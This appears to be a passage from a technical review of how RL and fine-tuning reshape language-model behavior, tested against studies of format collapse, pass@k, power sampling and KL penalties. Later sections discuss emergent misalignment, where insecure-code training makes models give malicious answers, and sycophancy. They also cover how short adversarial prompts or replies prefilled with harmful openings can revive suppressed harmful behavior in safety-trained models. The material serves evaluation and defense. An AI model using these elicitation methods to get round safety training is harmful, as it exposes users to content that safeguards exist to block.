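The result gives the formula less support than it might seem to, because the base models' scores didn't predict how fine-tuning would change them. One of the biases was a tendency to judge an argument's validity partly by whether its conclusion was believable. For valid arguments, the original developers' fine-tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the cross-trained models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. The formula has no such hidden quantity. It uses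 the probabilities of whole responses, which can be very different in two models with the same average score. A developer who measured only the score couldn't have predicted which model's score would rise and which would fall.

### Which pretrained format does reinforcement learning amplify?

To know exactly what the pretraining data contained, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small models from scratch. The data included general mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contained solutions written as code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, rewarding correct answers with 1 and all others with 0, and tracked how often each model used each format.

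In most runs, the model soon used a single format almost exclusively, usually the one that had been most accurate before training. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. It switched to the more accurate TinyGSM format within one pass through the training problems. The formula predicts a shift in this direction, since a format's share of solutions grows if they receive more reward than average.

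In two other cases, reinforcement learning favored a format that had been less accurate than TinyGSM. In the first, the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The base model used OpenMathInstruct1 and TinyGSM in similar proportions to before, but reinforcement learning now favored OpenMathInstruct1, and overall accuracy fell. In the second, a larger model with 1 billion parameters came to favor ordinary language, which had been its least common format. The larger model still ended up more accurate than the smaller one.

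The formula also does not explain why a single format took over. Suppose format i has a base share pᵢ and its solutions are correct with probability aᵢ. The average weight of its solutions is then 1 + aᵢ(exp(1/β) − 1). Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.001 in one run and 0.01 in another. At either value, exp(1/β) is so large that each format's share at the optimum is proportional to pᵢaᵢ. If TinyGSM had been three times as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares of 28% and 62% would have led to about 58% TinyGSM and 42% OpenMathInstruct1, ignoring other formats. TinyGSM would have had to be about 42 times as accurate to reach 95%.

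In the experiment, the larger β preserved some ordinary-language solutions that disappeared with the smaller one. The optimum is practically the same at both values, so it can't explain this either. The penalty must have affected how training proceeded.

The researchers also tried expert iteration, in which the model generates 64 solutions to each problem and the base model then learns to imitate the correct ones. Except that duplicate solutions are removed, this is close to training directly on the formula's optimum at very small β. It produced only a mild shift toward one format, as the formula predicts, but the resulting model was less accurate than one trained with the standard algorithm. The formula therefore seems to describe the reweighted data better than it describes what reinforcement learning does in practice.

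### Does reinforcement learning only reweight reasoning abilities?

Reasoning needs separate treatment because solving a problem depends on what a model can do as well as what it tends to do. A model may produce a correct solution so rarely that, in practice, it can't solve the problem. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

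Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

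Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The base model also assigned relatively high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two competition problems.

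With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, exponential reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem, so pass@k can't fall for any number of attempts k. The losses that Yue and colleagues found at large k therefore mean that training did worse than ideal reweighting, though many people take their results as evidence that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can do. When they added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, accuracy on the first attempt was similar, but pass@128 was much lower.

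The claim that a solution was "already in the base model" also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model could produce almost any solution with enough of them. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal model at β = 0.05 would solve it more than 99% of the time. Most people would call that a new ability, even though it comes only from reweighting. In practice, the model would probably never produce a correct solution to reward during training.

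Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that most of these training runs were short, and that longer training could let a model find and build on solutions that the base model almost never produces. Yue and colleagues leave this possibility open. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They also found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, improved results at every k they tested. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce pass@k. After training on grade-school problems, the 1-billion-parameter models in *Echo Chamber* improved at pass@64 on a much harder competition, even though their first-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

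### Reweighting without training

If reinforcement learning only reweights the base model, similar results should be possible without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this by raising the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α and rescaling, which sharpens the distribution in the same way as typicality bias. This is equivalent to exponential reweighting with the response's log probability under the base model as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). The sampler repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and accepts or rejects each change. It uses no training and no information about which answers are correct, yet it was about as accurate as a leading reinforcement learning method.

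Later versions made this power sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speedups of 7 to 40 times and results that match or beat the original sampler's in 13 of 16 tests. Its pass@k kept rising with more attempts, while models trained by reinforcement learning stopped improving. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrated the rewriting on points where the model was uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, they reached 75.8% on MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test.

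The results were different on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) compared power sampling with reinforcement learning using the same models and response-length limit. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

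This is evidence against using the base model's own probabilities as a substitute for a reward, but not against reweighting by correctness, because the most probable solution to a hard problem is often wrong. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a model trained to match the power distribution more accurately than earlier samplers had. The trained model did better than ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

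Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain from reinforcement learning. They let the base model write each response, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's instead. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

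Changing so few tokens fits the control-cost view, in which the best controller departs from the default only where doing so affects the outcome. It doesn't prove that view, because training that taught a model something new might also change few tokens. The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of the gain in accuracy is therefore possible with a smaller loss of variety, as the formula implies.

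By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. For the open models tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters, most of the improvement seems to come from more reliably producing solutions the base model could already produce. Sharpening the base model's probabilities is not enough to reproduce this improvement on hard problems. These experiments provide little evidence about much longer training of larger models.

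### Successes, failures and untested cases

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models with higher base rates of misalignment stay more misaligned | Correlation of 0.88 in log-odds across eleven models | Mostly correct, with clear exceptions |
| Identical post-training shifts every model's log-odds equally | Shifts from −1.04 to +0.33 among the four main models | Failed, though averaging over questions may be partly responsible |
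| Planted behaviors persist if training gives no reason to change them | Three of four persisted, and the one that safety training targeted did not | Correct in direction; size unknown |
| Models with different defaults stay different after the same fine-tuning | Bias patterns followed the pretrained model more than the dataset | Correct, but the base models' bias scores did not predict the direction |
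| Reinforcement learning favors the more accurate format | True in most runs, with at least two exceptions | Mostly correct |
| Several formats survive if each gives correct answers | One format usually took over, but expert iteration kept a mixture | Failed for standard reinforcement learning |
| Training on correctness never reduces pass@k | Base models overtook trained models at large k | Failed |
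| Rewards and base samples predict the final rate of a disposition | No study here measured all three | Untested |
| Prolonged training stays within what reweighting could achieve | The experiments here used limited training | Untested |

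## Finding why a trained model departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible model for a given default, reward and β. A trained model may differ from it because training stopped short of the optimum, because developers dropped the KL penalty or changed its reference, because all prompts share the same parameters, or because training was supervised and used no reward. These causes have different observable effects, so a developer can often tell which one is responsible.

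### Training that stalls before the optimum

REINFORCE, the method underlying PPO and similar algorithms, works by adjusting each response's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability. If every response has its own logit, one training step changes it in proportion to

π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward ).

The factor π(y) gives common responses larger updates. Suppose a base model gives the best answer 10% of the time, a decent answer 80% of the time and a bad answer 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.82. The best answer exceeds this average by more than the decent one does, but the model gives the decent answer eight times as often, so the decent answer's logit rises about 3.6 times as fast. With small steps, the best answer's share falls to just under 8% before it starts to recover, by which point the average reward has risen to 0.89. At the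 formula's optimum, though, the best answer is always at least as common as in the base model.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this effect can be exponentially worse. They measure coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so a lower number is better. For any tolerance ε up to 1/64, they construct a single-prompt problem in which the base model needs at most six samples. Before REINFORCE settles within ε of the highest possible reward, that number rises to roughly exp(c/√ε), where c is a constant. If c were 1, it would reach about 22,000 samples at ε = 0.01 and 485 million at ε = 0.0025. The average reward rises throughout, so the collapse in coverage doesn't show in the reward curve. Training then stalls, because a response the model almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the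 gradient.

The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can explain the collapse. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it. The model can come within ε of the highest reward only if β isn't much larger than ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the model back only after the best response has become exponentially rare. The optimum here is fine, but training takes exponentially long to reach it, whereas in the other kind of collapse a small β makes the optimum itself collapsed.

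The theorem shows that such problems exist but doesn't show how common they are. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to occur in practice, but they demonstrate it only in a simulation of a modified version of the constructed problem. Coverage collapse would explain why base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts at a problem, which could not happen under ideal reweighting. Other training failures could also explain this result, including gradients that concentrate on a reply's first tokens, which the next section covers.

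A developer can estimate how far a trained model falls short of the optimum. The derivation of the formula shows that a model's expected reward minus its control cost is lower than β log Z by β times its divergence from the optimum. Scored samples from the base model give an estimate of β log Z, and samples from the trained model give its reward and control cost. In the earlier refusal example with β = 0.25, reward minus control cost is 0.685 at the optimum. If the trained model reached only 0.60, it would be 0.34 nats from the optimum. The estimate of Z is often too low when rare responses matter, so a small measured shortfall doesn't show that the model is close to the optimum.

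A large shortfall means that the model missed the optimum, but the cause could be either the optimizer or a network that can't represent the optimum. In coverage collapse, reward stops rising even though the best of many samples from the base model is still better than the best of many from the trained model. If training the network to imitate those better responses then improves the score, the network could represent a better model and the optimizer failed to find it.

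### Penalties with a moving reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference model repeatedly. Training begins with a strong penalty for leaving the base model, which keeps the first round of changes small and easy to learn. The result becomes the reference for the next round, and so on. If every round reaches its own optimum, then after t rounds

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( t r(y)/β ).

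Each round multiplies the weights again, so t rounds have the same effect as a single run with β/t. In the earlier sycophancy example, agreeing with a false belief earned 0.2 more reward than correcting it. At β = 1, the first round raises agreement only from 20% to 23%, but agreement reaches 65% after 10 rounds and 99% after 30. Each round ends within about 0.005 nats of its own reference, but the final model is 1.5 nats from the base model, so a developer who monitored only each round's penalty would miss the change.

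Resets protect coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts the model's chance of producing a best response never falls below half the base model's. After t rounds, the average reward is within β log(2C)/t of the maximum, where C is the base model's coverage. But resets also multiply the reweightings from each round together, which can turn a small error in the reward into a strong tendency in the model's responses.

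Some algorithms with resets also change the formula within each round. Moonshot trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with an update that replaces β log Z, which is hard to estimate from a few samples, with the average reward. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) shows that this is equivalent to adding a chi-square cost to the KL cost. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.05. The standard formula, exponential reweighting, predicts about one answer in 54 million to be wrong after one round, whereas the Kimi update's optimum leaves one in ten wrong.

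### What current recipes do

RLHF typically keeps a penalty for departing from a fixed reference, often the supervised checkpoint, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Practice varies more when a program checks the answers. Huang and colleagues find little agreement among the recipes for leading open models, and they cite examples of each approach:

| Reference model | Examples | Consequence for predictions |
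|---|---|---|
| Fixed | InstructGPT, Tülu 3 | The formula applies with the stated β |
| Reset during training | DeepSeek-R1, ProRL, Kimi K1.5 and K2 | The weights multiply with each reset |
| No penalty | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, OLMo 3 | The result depends on the algorithm and the length of training |

Smaller projects in 2026 were just as divided. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, kept a frozen reference and a penalty weight of 0.1. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) set the weight to zero in its main experiments, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used no penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the reference because the two GPUs available did not have enough memory for a second model.

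Dropping the penalty can make training unstable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of a reply, GRPO's error rose during training without a penalty for departing from the model that had generated the current batch. That penalty steadies each update but doesn't tie the model to its original default.

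A developer can usually find a missing or moving reference in the training configuration. If the configuration is unavailable, the developer can use the odds rule to calculate an effective β, which is the reward gap between two kinds of response divided by the change in their log-odds. In the example with resets, ten rounds change the log-odds by 2 for a gap of 0.2, so the effective β is 0.1 although the stated value is 1. If several pairs of responses give roughly the same effective β, training has acted like reweighting with a weaker penalty than stated. If the values differ widely, a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the departure.

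### Why training without a penalty can stay near the base model

With a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for distance from the base model, every model that is always right is optimal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning still favors the solutions closest to its starting point, because it learns from the model's own samples. It can reinforce only what the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward any set of examples.

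The experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. As these models became more accurate on the new task, their scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed, while the models trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at old tasks as they improved on the new one.

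To find out what determined this forgetting, the researchers built a toy task in which a small network classified images of digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different solutions were perfect. They measured forgetting on a task the network had learned earlier, classifying clothing. The forward KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The ordinary KL divergence did almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the parameters had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

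Two further experiments suggest that distance from the default matters more than the choice of algorithm. In the toy task, the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the science questions, reinforcing only the model's own correct samples, without penalizing wrong answers, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Training on other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

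Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the family that includes REINFORCE) converges to the fully correct model closest to its starting point. This is also the formula's optimum as β approaches zero. Their argument treats each update as reweighting the current outputs by reward and then refitting the model to the reweighted outputs. Under this procedure, two correct answers that begin at 60% and 30% keep their 2-to-1 odds.

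The REINFORCE update described above does not preserve the ratios between correct answers. When each response has its own logit, the more common answer gets the larger increase at every step, so its lead keeps growing. A model that always gives the 60% answer would be 0.51 nats from the base model, compared with 0.11 for the closest fully correct model. Both distances are small, so a model can stay near its default and still stop giving a common correct answer. This may be why one solution format usually replaced the others in the small-model experiments on pretrained formats, although the formula predicts a mixture.

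In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.4 percentage points on other tasks after supervised training on an arithmetic game, and none after GRPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow precise instructions. They too attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to learning from the model's own samples.

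But the divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments, where the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). The comparison with Shenfeld and colleagues' result is rough, because they fitted curves and this correlation measures a straight-line relationship. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a divergence of only 3.0, but lost 0.9 points at a divergence of 34.9 when trained on a different task with a different method. Divergences for whole replies depend heavily on the task, so pooling tasks may have weakened the correlation. Even when two models trained on the same task, though, the one that diverged further sometimes forgot less.

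The divergence is therefore a useful warning when a developer compares runs on one task, but it doesn't identify which dispositions have changed. Both studies measured forgetting mainly as lost accuracy on benchmarks, which doesn't show whether a model has become more deceptive or sycophantic.

### How training on one response changes others

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward for one prompt can change responses to others, and the formula leaves out this effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of three models toward each side of six such differences, using supervised fine-tuning on all three models, DPO on one and RLHF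 on another. The models soon chose the favored side on almost every new question, as intended.

The models also became less steerable, meaning they increasingly failed to give the opposing answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Training hadn't included such prompts, so if adding an instruction to answer like a collectivist makes a question a different prompt, the formula predicts no change in how a model responds to it. Yet steerability declined under all three methods, including on topics the researchers had kept out of training. It declined more when the penalty was weaker. Noise from sampled answers can't explain the decline in the RLHF runs, because the researchers calculated the expected reward and the KL divergence exactly over the two answers.

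A model might fail to follow an instruction to take the opposing view because it refuses or because it can no longer identify which answer expresses that view. To find out which, the researchers showed the models both answers and asked which one matched a described perspective. This recognition ability declined at nearly the same rate as steerability, and the models rarely followed an instruction when they failed the corresponding recognition question. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

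The researchers then took Llama models whose recognition and steerability had fallen almost to zero and briefly trained them on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained preference. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery may have carried over directly from one to the other. The result shows that the default answer can stay the same while the model's response to instructions changes completely, so a test of the default alone would miss both the loss and the recovery.

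A developer can detect an effect of shared parameters by measuring the model's responses to prompts that training did not cover or reward. The developer can choose these prompts in advance, some close to the training topic and some far from it. The formula predicts no change on any of them, so any consistent change is evidence of spillover.

### Two accounts of emergent misalignment

The best-known case of spillover is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, even though the training examples contained no such answers. Researchers have since proposed two main explanations.

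On the first account, the model reverts to its base behavior. Safety training had made harmful replies rare without removing them, and the new training undoes that change. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after further training on insecure code. He measured the probability each assigned to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous people. The base model and the model trained on insecure code assigned it similar probabilities, while the instruction-trained model assigned it a much lower one. He reports that the pattern holds across datasets, but his evidence comes from a single family of models.

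On the second account, training activates a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, labeled a "toxic persona", became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the models' behavior.

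Wang and colleagues also found that supervised training on bad advice made versions of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as it made the standard version. This is hard to explain as simple reversion, because these versions had no safety training to lose. But OpenAI had trained them to answer every request helpfully, so they weren't raw base models, and the bad advice could still have eroded that training.

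The most extensive test so far gives each account some support. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Models that started out better aligned declined more, as the reversion account predicts, but they also had more room to decline. The paper cautions that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. However, two base models became misaligned in one of their two runs, which is hard to explain as a loss of alignment training.

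Reversion and persona activation are compatible explanations if the persona is a mode of the base model. In that case, pretraining supplies the persona, safety training makes it rare, and training on insecure code or bad advice makes it common again. But pure reversion should raise the odds of a malicious reply no higher than the base model's, whereas activating a persona could raise them above that level. Comparing a misaligned model with its base model on many prompts would test this difference better than comparing it only with the safety-trained version.

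Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early often avoids the misalignment. They saved copies of the models throughout training and looked for the last copy in each run that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. Of the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, five had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill by that point, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions deteriorated sharply. Saved copies of GPT-4o were unavailable, but using a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

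A copy that shows no significant difference may still be slightly misaligned, since the researchers scored only 720 completions per model. But most of the misalignment developed after the models had learned most of the task, so learning the task did not require it. The formula can't predict this timing, because it describes an endpoint and doesn't include training time. When behavior outside the training task keeps changing after performance on the task has leveled off, shared parameters are a likely cause, and an earlier copy of the model may be better.

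Undoing the change can also be quick. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The next section addresses whether such a repair removes the persona or only makes it rare again.

### Supervised training and its own target

Most experiments on emergent misalignment used supervised fine-tuning, to which the formula does not apply even in principle, because the model is trained only to imitate examples, with no reward and no control cost. With enough capacity and training, the model reproduces the distribution of the examples. If every prompt has a single example reply, an ideally trained model gives that reply a probability of one, whatever probability the base model gave it.

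The base model therefore affects the outcome only through where training starts, how long it lasts and how the examples generalize. Suppose 30% of the example replies to a type of request are refusals. A base model that refuses 10% of the time and one that refuses 50% of the time both move toward 30%. Reaching it would shift the first model's log-odds of refusing by +1.35 and the second's by −0.85. Under the odds rule, the same reward would have shifted both by the same amount. This convergence may be why the models with different pretraining text about AI became more alike after identical post-training.

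Fine-tuning can change a model a lot even when the training examples are close to the base model's own behavior. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues trained models on correct replies that the models had written before training. As with expert iteration, these examples nearly match the formula's target at a very small β. But after Llama 3.2 1B was trained this way on a test of general knowledge, it scored 34.6 points lower on other tasks, and its forward KL divergence from the original model was 39.3. After GRPO, the drop was 0.3 points and the divergence was 4.1.

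The models trained twice on a limited set of replies at a fairly high learning rate, so they may have fitted those particular replies instead of the wider distribution. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also limited progress on the new task. Generating fresh replies at the start of each pass through the data worked better. The models then matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting.

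Supervised fine-tuning is the likely cause of a departure when a model's rates move toward those in its training examples, and when different base models become more alike after training on the same data. A developer can check this by labeling a sample of the examples to see how often they show the disposition. If 30% of them show it and the trained model shows it 30% of the time, the examples can explain the result without a reward. If reinforcement learning follows supervised training, the developer should use the examples to predict the model's rates after the supervised stage, measure the rates at that checkpoint, and apply the formula only to the reinforcement learning stage, with the checkpoint as the starting point.

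## Testing whether a harmful mode is gone or only rare

A developer who says that training removed a harmful behavior could mean that the behavior is now rare on ordinary prompts, rare in every context, hard to restore by further training, or impossible for the model's internal machinery to produce. A model can pass the test for one of these claims and fail another.

| Claim | Test | What a pass proves |
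|---|---|---|
| Rare on ordinary prompts | Sample replies to prompts from normal use and count the failures | The failure rate on such prompts is below a known limit |
| Rare in every context | Search for contexts that bring the behavior back, including replies that already begin harmfully | The search found no such context, though others may exist |
| Costly to restore | Train the model toward the behavior, and do the same to a model that never had it | With that training method, restoring the behavior costs about as much as teaching it |
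| No usable internal machinery | Look for traces of the behavior in the model's internal activity, and check whether altering that activity revives it | Those methods found nothing usable |

If a mode is rare on ordinary prompts but common in some other context, training has only suppressed it. The mode is gone only if it stays absent across contexts and restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it from scratch.

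### Counting failures on ordinary prompts

If a behavior's true rate is p, then n independent trials contain no failures with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/n, the limit used earlier for unseen modes. If a test of 1,000 replies finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million replies without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

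Training can easily make a mode rarer than this kind of test can measure. As shown earlier, a modest reward gap can reduce a common mode to one in a million at the optimum, and few evaluations include three million replies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), for example, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave no harmful replies to 330 harmful instructions, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.9%. In another experiment in the same paper, the model's starting rate was 1.5%, which suggests that results can depend heavily on the exact test conditions.

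The trials must also be independent, and repeated samples from the same prompts are not. If one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm and the rest never do, a test with 1,000 prompts will miss the problem 90% of the time, even if the developer samples thousands of replies to each. If the judge overlooks half of all harmful replies, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Passing the test shows how the model is likely to behave on prompts like the ones tested, but gives little evidence about prompts a user chooses to make it fail.

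### Can some prompt always bring the behavior back?

No test can try every context, so Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) looked for a general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with weight α. A prompt changes these weights by Bayes' rule, so text more typical of the bad component increases that component's weight. Suppose the log-probability of each sentence from the bad component is, on average, at least d nats higher under that component than under the good one. (The paper calls this quantity β, but it is unrelated to the cost weight.) Each such sentence in the prompt then adds at least d nats, on average, to the log-odds of the bad component.

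Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 to 1. They prove that there is a prompt of about

( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d

sentences after which the model behaves almost as badly as the bad component, where ε is the allowed difference in score. The length grows only with the logarithm of the mode's rarity. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in a million needs a prompt of 3.5 sentences, and one with a weight of one in a billion needs 4.9. At β = 0.1, making a mode a thousand times rarer takes an additional reward gap of 0.69, and here it would lengthen the prompt by only 1.4 sentences.

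The theorem's proof needs stronger assumptions than the paper's summary, which refers to any behavior with a finite probability. The proof requires a bad component that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one, sentence after sentence. If a model produces a harmful sentence once in a million, regardless of what came before, the behavior has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more common. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because long runs of harmful text are too improbable for a persistently bad component to make up any fixed share of the distribution.

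The main question is therefore whether harmful text makes further harmful text more likely. In language models it usually does, because pretraining teaches them to continue a text with similar text. Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they used a version fine-tuned to show the bad behavior as a stand-in for the harmful component. A curve fitted to the results predicted that about three harmful sentences would be enough to change the model's behavior, and it changed at about that length.

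Wolf and colleagues also estimated that d was about five times smaller in the raw pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjecture that preference training may therefore make a bad component rarer but easier to single out. If α fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion while d rose from 4 to 20, the prompt in the theorem would shrink from 2.7 sentences to 1.2.

The theorem concerns a model with fixed parameters and no other safeguards. A limit on prompt length could block the prompt in principle. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs more text to overcome them. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge both points and recommend methods that control the model while it runs. They also describe their mixture as only one way to model a system with several personas. The theorem gives developers good reason to test unusual contexts,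 but it doesn't prove that every rare behavior has a prompt that makes it common.

### Safety training that changes only the opening

It is important to test replies that already begin harmfully, because safety training changes many models little after the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on harmful replies, and found that the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50% as the harmful text at the start of the reply got longer.

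The base models show why changing the opening of a reply is enough to pass an ordinary test. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but when its replies had to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. The base models had already learned that refusals usually continue as refusals, so safety training mainly had to make refusal openings more likely.

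Exponential reweighting doesn't always give this result. In the earlier refusal example, rewarding harmless endings also made replies with a compliant opening much safer. When the rater read only the opening, those replies stayed as harmful as before. The chat models look more like this second case, although their developers presumably judged whole replies.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that a shallow change is optimal under the usual objective. As the earlier proof showed, if the opening determines whether a reply is harmful, all its continuations get the same reward, which cancels. Young extends this to cases where the opening only partly determines harm. The paper defines a token's harm information as the average amount by which seeing that token reduces the variance of the harm score. When the penalty is strong, the divergence from the base model at each position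 is at most roughly proportional to the harm information of the token there.

In the refusal example, the opening accounts for 59% of the variance in harm and the ending for 41%, so ideal training should change both. It would leave the ending unchanged only if compliant openings always led to harm and refusals never did.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the problem to gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts the parameters, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model learns to imitate a token it already assigns probability p, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1−p. The base model assigns low probability to the first words of a refusal but can predict much of the rest, so the early tokens get most of the push. They prove this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain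 of each later token.

The measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. On 256 harmful instructions, the base models' average probability for the next token rose sharply after the opening of both refusals and harmful replies. It settled at around 0.5, but the proof requires values near 1. At 0.5, a later token still gets half the maximum push. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and present the result as a soft version of their assumption.

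The two accounts lead to different remedies. A developer can tell them apart by scoring several continuations of the same harmful opening, some that comply and some that stop and refuse. If they all get the same score, the rewards cancel, and more training with the same reward won't help. If refusing scores higher but the model rarely does it, the optimum is safer than the trained model, and training fell short of it. One possible cause is weak gradients. Another, suggested by Qi and colleagues, is that a model that has learned to refuse rarely produces a harmful opening, so training seldom penalizes what follows one.

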